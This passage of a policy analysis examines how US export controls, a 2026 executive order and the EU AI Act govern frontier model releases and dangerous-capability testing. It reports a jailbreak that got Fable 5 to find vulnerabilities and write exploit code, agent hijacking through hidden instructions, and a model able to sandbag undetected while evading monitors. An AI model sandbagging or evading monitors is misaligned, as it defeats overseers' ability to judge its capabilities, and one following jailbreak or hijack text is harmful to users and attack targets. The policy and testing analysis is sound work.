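If a European company became a trusted partner, the EU deadlines could move earlier, because a provider can place a model on the market without releasing it to the public. Giving a bank in Frankfurt paid access on day −14 would probably count as placing it on the market, and the Model Report would then be due two weeks before the general release. The provider might argue that the preview was only testing, which the Act largely excludes before a model reaches the market. That argument would be weak if the bank was already using the model to protect its live systems. A provider with European partners should have at least the interim report ready when the preview begins.

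EU requirements can delay a launch in a few cases. A company without a Framework must leave two weeks between confirming one and releasing its model in the EU. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative before that release. The US review can also create more EU work shortly before launch. If officials find a weakness 20 days before launch and the provider adds a new safeguard, it may have to repeat some of its tests and rewrite part of the Model Report. The Code would still let it launch on time with an interim report and finish the full one within 15 business days.

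## Powers to restrict a model, and what happens when they collide

The 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to stop a release. In June 2026 the US government instead used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, then asked OpenAI to limit a launch. The European Commission has been able to restrict models under a formal procedure since 2 August, but was not publicly known to have done so by early December. If only one of the two governments objects to a model, the provider can satisfy both by withdrawing it, but not if one demands access that the other forbids.

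### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total.

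Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

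The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Using it, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said that the technique was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities.

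Anthropic later gave other models the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If those results are right, the Amazon report didn't show Fable 5 giving attackers anything new. The tests don't rule out that a variation on the technique would have unlocked more. Anthropic says the government presented its evidence only verbally, so outsiders can't check that more alarming possibility.

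On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

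Anthropic also made promises to the government, including earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing capacity for government research. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Early access, which the executive order describes as voluntary, thus became part of Anthropic's settlement with the government.

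### The GPT-5.6 preview

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

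No legal order backed the request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners", but called the preview the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, reported that a source had confirmed the day before that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a general launch. The launch followed on 9 July.

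A White House official rejected the phrase "green light," telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Altman's account makes the talks sound more important. He said in an interview that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with top officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He didn't say what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay of about two weeks made the model safer.

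### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export controls usually stop companies from shipping goods such as advanced chips, but the Export Administration Regulations also cover "technology", which includes technical information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the regulations under a 2018 statute. BIS can tell a single company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had already used them to block chip sales to China, but June 2026 was the first time the government used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

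Most users of a hosted model type a question and get an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. To treat this as an export, the government has to identify something that crosses a border or passes to a foreigner. Rozenshtein considers whether the model's weights, its answers or access to the running model could qualify.

The weights fit the regulations best, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign employees. It would do so through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein points out that this could deny access to some of the researchers needed to repair the model.

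A model's answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This arguably includes an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon. The letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, didn't rely on this argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or specifying which controlled items they might help to produce.

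Controls on access have the weakest support in the existing rules. BIS has traditionally treated a "release" of technology as handing over the technology itself, typically source code. It said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 user sees neither the model's code nor its weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

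The government's best reply is that access may pass on part of the technology through distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory that asks enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities, as Anthropic has often complained. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Experts can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule still exempts object code, so the possibility of extracting something valuable hasn't been enough to count as a release. This argument is good for foreigners inside the United States but weaker for users in Europe, because the exemption applies only to deemed exports. For users in Europe, the government would have to show that a provider "sends" a model abroad when only its answers leave the country.

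The provisions the letter cited raise further problems. One covers military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to all foreigners, including those from US allies. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, fits better but doesn't settle whether access is an export. A rule issued under President Biden had given the government a more direct route by creating a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

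No court ruled on the controls while they were in force. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over its loss of access on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. A court may now decide that the case is moot. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay, written after the letter became public, calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". This uncertainty gives providers little protection, because they have to obey such a letter within hours and could wait far longer for a judgment.

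### Whether the United States now licenses models

No federal law requires a licence to release an AI model, but critics argue that companies have begun to act as if they needed one, fearing that what happened to Anthropic could happen to them.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), an early critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, described the executive order as a de facto licensing regime on 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later made the fullest case for this view. Adam Conner wrote both that article and the Lawfare analysis that reaches the same conclusion, so the two shouldn't count as independent assessments.

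Conner argues that the steps together create a licensing regime, though no single one does. The Commerce Department showed on 12 June that it could remove a model from the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits it openly disliked, then waited for officials before launching. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to decide which organisations got new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. Conner worries most about abuse. He points out that officials using secret criteria could give one political party early access to a powerful model and refuse it to the other.

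The administration responds by citing the text of the executive order, which disclaims any mandatory licensing. The text is a good answer to the legal charge, but it is less convincing as a description of events. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* adds that the White House could not lawfully have created a permit requirement without a statute, and that courts would soon have stopped an attempt. But the lawsuit over the framework later revealed 28 messages, sent from 25 June, in which officials named cleared partners to AI companies. Those messages are hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement that the scope of a release rests "entirely with the companies".

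A second defence, on security grounds, is that officials may not have time to wait for Congress if they learn that a widely available model can help people break into computer systems. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic, too, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a transparent process set out in law. Much of the dispute is therefore about procedure and how far this administration can be trusted.

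The June order did little to build that trust. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar ones on other models with comparable hacking skills. This is consistent with retaliation. But the Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, once Anthropic had a fix and had made its commitments, which suggests the government also wanted the model back on sale.

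"Informal veto" describes the American arrangement better than "licence". A company that applies for a licence can normally read the criteria, get a decision and challenge a refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI had none of these protections. A licensing system would also have prevented Fable 5 from going on sale on 9 June without formal permission. Some evidence suggests that fear of a veto changes companies' behaviour, but it is based largely on the behaviour of OpenAI, which may also have cooperated because it wanted to influence the framework. HSF Kramer advises companies to take the threat seriously, since export controls could follow if they stay out of the voluntary process.

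The veto was also very blunt in its first use. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for options between inaction and a complete cut-off. To choose among them, officials would need a way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring four things: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak may score low on one measure and high on another. The Amazon technique added almost nothing to existing tools, on Anthropic's evidence, but it would not be hard for others to discover because it largely consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Governments would still have to decide which scores justify taking a model away from its users.

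### What Europeans lost

European customers lost Fable 5 at the same moment as Americans, but next time Americans might keep access. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it can comply with such orders. A company with that data could keep serving Americans while cutting off everyone else. The US government would then have less reason to lift the ban quickly, because American businesses would not lose the model as they did in June, and European companies might wait longer than 18 days to get it back.

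Access to the more capable Mythos models has already been unequal. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reports that the access restored on 26 June excluded organisations outside the US. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, had gone to about 200 organisations. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of them, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept it during the shutdown, but that ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that helps defend European networks, lost access.

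ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after the first selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The export controls account for only 18 days of that delay. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on access for other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad, so American caution may explain some of the rest. It is not publicly known how much of the delay was Anthropic's own choice.

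ENISA depends on Anthropic's agreement in a way that the AI Office, with its legal powers, does not.

### The Commission's powers

The powers come from the AI Act and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

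| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | To assess whether a provider complies with the Act |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Request compliance with the general model duties (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Request safeguards against a risk (Article 93) | When an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
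| Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Order interim measures (Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation) | When there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, at first sight, an infringement |

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. A warning from the scientific panel can prompt an investigation of systemic risks. A request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. The Office can first talk to the provider about its testing and safeguards, and may find that it doesn't need access to the model.

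When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask to use the model through a programming interface, as customers do, and to see its source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can demand the same access as the provider's employees, and it can make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation, but they must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission checks whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

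Deep access alone isn't enough for the Office to know what to conclude. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that providers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. An evaluator can run a model thousands of times without learning why its developer considered a certain level of risk acceptable.

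Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can "request" measures ranging from a new safeguard to a complete recall, but a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. A provider can recall a hosted model by switching off access, but if it has published the weights, it can only stop offering the download and can't delete the copies others already have. The provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding and accept as resolving the matter. Anthropic reached a similar settlement with the US government in June, though no public decision set out its terms.

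The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, withholds or falsifies information, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation. It can fine a provider for refusing access even if the model turns out to be harmless.

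Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Investigative steps can restart that period, but it normally can't exceed ten years in total. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

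These safeguards are far stronger than what Anthropic had on 12 June, but they apply to fines, and the Commission can impose interim measures before any of them apply. It can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement before a full investigation. The implementing regulation sets no minimum time for a provider to respond beforehand. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the Commission introduced it in that regulation and Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. The provider would probably have to take the model off the market during the case.

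### When one government objects to a model

The United States has already restricted models that the EU had not. During the June shutdown, EU law did not prevent Anthropic from selling Fable 5 in Europe. Anthropic could still obey both governments, because the AI Act doesn't oblige a provider to keep a model on sale. As the stricter government, the United States determined whether the model was available in either market.

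The reverse case is still hypothetical. Suppose American officials raise no objection to a model, but the AI Office finds its safeguards against biological misuse inadequate. In the EU, the provider would have to add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it could keep selling the model unchanged in the United States. American testing would not protect the provider in the EU, because the AI Act gives no legal effect to another country's clearance and the White House denies that it grants any. The provider could show the test results to the AI Office as evidence if secrecy rules allowed, but results from a cyber test would be of little use in a dispute about biological safeguards.

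Such a case could still become a political conflict. Stan reports that Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July. A Commission order to withdraw a leading American model might bring a similar threat, and officials may weigh that risk when they decide how hard to press a provider. Neither the threat nor the Commission's response would change the provider's legal obligations.

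### When one government forbids access that the other demands

A direct legal conflict would arise if the AI Office demanded access to a model while a US order like the one of 12 June was in force. This hasn't happened. In June the Commission couldn't yet enforce model providers' obligations, and ENISA had no right under Article 92 to demand access.

Suppose the AI Office gives a provider three weeks to open a model for evaluation, and the US Commerce Department then bars all foreign nationals from using it. The Office's staff in Brussels are foreign nationals. If the provider gives them access, it breaks the American order. If it refuses, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it, because the refusal is knowing. Article 92 makes no exception for a provider whose home country forbids access.

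To gain time, the provider could apply to the Commerce Department for a licence covering the evaluation, or ask the Commission for an extension, which the implementing regulation permits if the request is well founded and arrives before the deadline. It might also propose that an American expert test the model in the United States on the Commission's behalf. That might not work, because the June letter's definition of foreign nationals also includes organisations incorporated outside the United States, and the Commerce Department could treat the expert as acting for one.

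If all of this failed, an American company would probably obey the US government. Breaches of export controls can bring criminal as well as civil penalties, whereas the Commission can only fine the company and restrict its model. The Commission can also choose not to impose a fine, and must consider proportionality and the gravity of the infringement if it does. The provider would have a good argument for leniency if it had tried to get the American order changed. But if the Office can't examine a model, it may decide that the model can't stay on the market, and the provider could then lose its European sales even without a fine.

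The conflict would be hardest to resolve if the AI Office asked for a model's weights. The American argument that ordinary use of a model is an export is doubtful, so a provider asked only for API access could reasonably contest a US order blocking it. Handing weights to a foreign authority is much closer to what export controls were written for. The Office is therefore most likely to avoid a conflict if it requests no deeper access than its evaluation needs, which the implementing regulation already requires in principle.

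Logging could cause a smaller conflict. The unpublished US framework, as Axios described it, calls for detailed logs of who uses a model under review, while the Commission can require a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's evaluators. These demands would clash only if both governments examined the same copy of a model at the same time, and giving each a separate copy might solve the problem.

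Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to Martino Lena. Permanent teams would spare the Office from negotiating access for each evaluation. But an order like the June one would immediately end their access, because that order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States.

### The dispute over British testing

The closest real example of the US limiting a foreign government's testing involves Britain. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. The reason it gave was "Because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The companies didn't object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1, according to a Politico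 report cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

The administration reversed its request within weeks. American developers can again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute had tested models by agreement with the companies, so the companies broke no British law by holding models back.

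If the White House asked a provider to refuse a formal evaluation by the AI Office, the provider could not argue that American law left it no choice, as it could under an export order. The informal approach that worked with OpenAI in June could therefore expose a provider to a larger European fine than a binding order would.

It is not publicly known whether the US voluntary framework contains a limit of this kind. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments, and the reversal on Britain doesn't answer the question for the EU. Companies in the framework can read its text. A provider that finds such a limit there would need to get an exception for the AI Office before joining, because a voluntary promise to the US government does not suspend the provider's duties under EU law.

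## Testing for dangerous capabilities

A provider that has signed the Code of Practice must assess its model for at least four systemic risks, while Executive Order 14409 covers only one of them, cyberattacks. The provider can therefore use its own cyber tests for both. Results from US government tests are harder to use in Europe, because some are classified and the Code requires much more information about a test than its score.

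### What each side wants to know

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model could make it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or make an attack much more harmful.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
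- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination and concentration of power. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. Providers could dispute whether a given risk meets these conditions. For example, a provider might claim that bias isn't specific to advanced capabilities, because much weaker models also give biased answers.

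The published American order mentions no danger besides cyberattacks, though the August framework may be broader, going by Axios' account of it.

CAISI, which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, has a wider remit than the order's. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre also looks for backdoors in models from adversary countries. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the centre plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

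CAISI's reports on Chinese models give an idea of what its evaluations involve. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the model's hacking skills and its general ability in software, science and mathematics. It also tested resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Other tests checked whether the model refused dangerous cyber and biology requests. The biology test recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. It therefore provides some evidence about safeguards but little about how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

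A newer chemistry test comes closer to measuring that. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses that Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

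| Subject | Code of Practice | Executive Order 14409 | CAISI's stated priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Always | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Always | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Always | Not mentioned | Not named |
| Loss of control | Always | Not mentioned | Not named |
| Harmful manipulation | Always | Not mentioned | Only foreign influence through adversaries' models |
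| Other risks, such as those to fundamental rights | If systemic | Not mentioned | Not named |

### How a signatory assesses a risk

A signatory runs lighter tests at chosen points during development and must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market. The flagship model from the earlier sections can serve as an example for cyber offence.

The provider starts by writing scenarios that describe how the harm could happen. In one, a small criminal group with little expertise might use the flagship model to enter a hospital's network and lock its patient records. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail but gives no figure. The scenarios later determine which attackers the testers have to imitate.

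Next, the provider evaluates the model with methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. It can use question sets, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. It can also run human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. For the hospital scenario, it might test the model on a simulated network, then measure how much novices can do with its help. Some testing must be open-ended, to reveal abilities nobody had thought to look for.

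A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. The Code calls this effort elicitation, and requires testers to at least match the resources of the attackers in their scenarios. If criminals could give the model hacking tools, let it work for days and retry after every failure, a test with one short attempt would underestimate the danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight AI companies with this requirement. Its examples of greater effort include flexible limits on how much text a model can process in cyber tests, and CBRN results that count as a success if any of five attempts succeeds.

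Testers must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This doesn't mean the model sandbags in ordinary tests, but a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence of what it can do than a high score. The problem affects US benchmarks and EU documentation equally.

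To be rigorous, the tests must also produce results that are accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The provider then combines these results with other information, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate as a probability or in words such as "moderate".

### Deciding what risk is acceptable

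The provider compares its findings with the risk tiers it defined in its Safety and Security Framework. For each of the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The provider must explain which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or attackers get round the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider can't release the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

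The Code leaves companies to set their own risk tiers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risks. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The choice of tier was therefore partly a matter of opinion, even though the Code requires tiers to be measurable.

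A provider can still release a model that reaches a high tier. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra broadly even though it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Code allows this if the safeguards make the risk acceptable. But the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had no level above Critical. If that is still so, the company would need to add one, because the Code requires at least one tier to remain unreached.

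### Who has to run the tests

The Code requires both the provider's own testers and independent external testers to evaluate the model for each systemic risk. Both groups need relevant expertise, enough computing power and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers also need adequate access to the model, which can include its internal calculations, the reasoning text it writes before answering, and a version with as few safeguards as possible.

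An external evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions or the model's answers without permission, because it could learn what the test contains and prepare its next model for it.

A provider doesn't need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment and have a Model Report at the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and must not create materially different risk scenarios. The flagship would fail this test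 for cyber offence if it was clearly better at hacking than its predecessors, but a smaller version of it might pass.

The Code also excuses a provider from outside evaluation if it looks for qualified evaluators early and finds none. Its example of a suitable search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The provider must then treat the lack of an outside opinion as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

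*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) argues that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time. It criticises the Code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The Code does list several kinds of access but leaves the provider to judge which ones a particular test needs.

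US testing could make it harder for a provider to choose the narrowest reading. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The Model Report must describe the access that external evaluators received, so a provider that gave CAISI a version without safeguards would struggle to explain to the AI Office why its other evaluators got only the public version.

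### Whether an American government test can count in Europe

The Code does not exclude government agencies as external evaluators, so a CAISI test of the flagship model's hacking capabilities could in principle support the provider's assessment of cyber offence. Secrecy is the most serious of several obstacles to this.

Under section 3(a) of the order, agencies share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a provider may learn only whether its model is covered. If it receives classified details, it would normally need permission under US secrecy law to pass them to the AI Office, even if the Office offered to keep them confidential.

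This could be awkward for a signatory that American law requires to keep some evaluation results confidential, because the Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The Code doesn't limit that duty to the signatory's own tests. It makes a confidentiality exception for external evaluators' reports, but has no equally explicit one for results. One of its recitals preserves confidentiality "to the extent required by Union law", which doesn't obviously help a company bound by American law.

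The provider can avoid part of the problem by running an unclassified test of the same skills. The Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its methods. The unclassified test would give the AI Office usable evidence, but the provider would have to do similar work twice, and nobody outside the classified process could check how closely the two tests match.

Unclassified CAISI results are easier to share if the provider's agreement allows it, but for each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. CAISI has reason to withhold some of this information. Its agent-hijacking test is private, and DualChem's makers kept the data from developers because models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, as Scale's head of policy told FedScoop.

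A provider also cannot count on CAISI to publish its findings. The centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and members of Congress began asking in August why its safety reports had stopped.

A provider could use CAISI's test results in its Model Report even if CAISI tested a different version of the model from the one released in Europe. CAISI may test a model with its safeguards off and before training is complete. The Code requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do, and a CAISI test without safeguards could supply part of the evidence for the latter. The provider would have to add tests of the safeguards themselves and explain what it changed after CAISI had finished. If later training made the model better at hacking, for example,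 CAISI's score would be too low.

"Safeguards off" can also mean different things. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI compared that model with American models whose system-level safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, had been disabled, but which were still trained to refuse some requests. A European evaluator with a version of one of these models trained to refuse almost nothing might get higher scores on the same tasks.

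The US and EU thresholds serve different purposes. The classified US threshold determines whether the federal process covers a model, while an EU tier helps the provider decide whether the risk is acceptable and which safeguards are needed. If the flagship were found to be "covered", the AI Office would learn that the NSA considers its cyber capabilities advanced, but not whether the provider's safeguards are good enough. A finding that a model is not covered gives no information about weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

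### CAISI as an external evaluator

CAISI would have to meet the Code's conditions to count as one of the provider's external evaluators rather than as a source of extra evidence. The Code suggests 20 business days for testing. The order allows up to 30 days of government access, which might be just enough, since 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays. A public holiday or a late start could make the test shorter than the Code suggests. A shorter test isn't automatically inadequate, but the provider would have to justify it.

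CAISI would probably pass the test of independence, since it has a federal budget of $10 million a year and the companies don't control its conclusions. Anthropic's promise in June to provide computing capacity for government research might call CAISI's operational independence into question, depending largely on whether CAISI needed that capacity for its tests.

The Code's definition covers dependence on the provider but not on a government. ABC News reports that CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear CAISI's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money. NIST says CAISI's official tasks also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Office could reasonably wonder whether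 CAISI would volunteer a finding that might get an American model restricted in Europe.

A careful provider would therefore use CAISI's results as supporting evidence and appoint another external evaluator for cyber offence. It needs external evaluators for loss of control and harmful manipulation in any case, unless one of the Code's exceptions applies.

A company may have to tell the AI Office that US officials influenced a release even when it can't report their test results. A signatory must describe in its Framework whether and how input from governments influences its release decisions, and must state in the Model Report whether outside input informed the decision about that model. A company that limited a launch at the White House's request would therefore have to tell the AI Office, even if it never learned which test result had worried officials.

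### The case for one cyber test in two files

These obstacles mostly concern tests that the US government runs. A provider owns the records of its own tests and can normally share them with both EU and US authorities, so it can use one well-documented cyber test for both.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, is a good candidate. It tests a model on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far the model gets, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. In CAISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available points, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned 40.7% and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%.

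To use the same test for both CAISI and the Code, a provider would record the exact model version, its safeguards and tools, the limits on each attempt and the complete transcripts. It could give CAISI the score on a benchmark the centre already uses, and put the same score in the Model Report with the description and samples the Code requires. The Code doesn't require signatories to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and its recitals encourage them to share evaluation methods.

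The UK and US governments have already relied on the same set of tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) gave joint results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The two institutes used ExploitBench and The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

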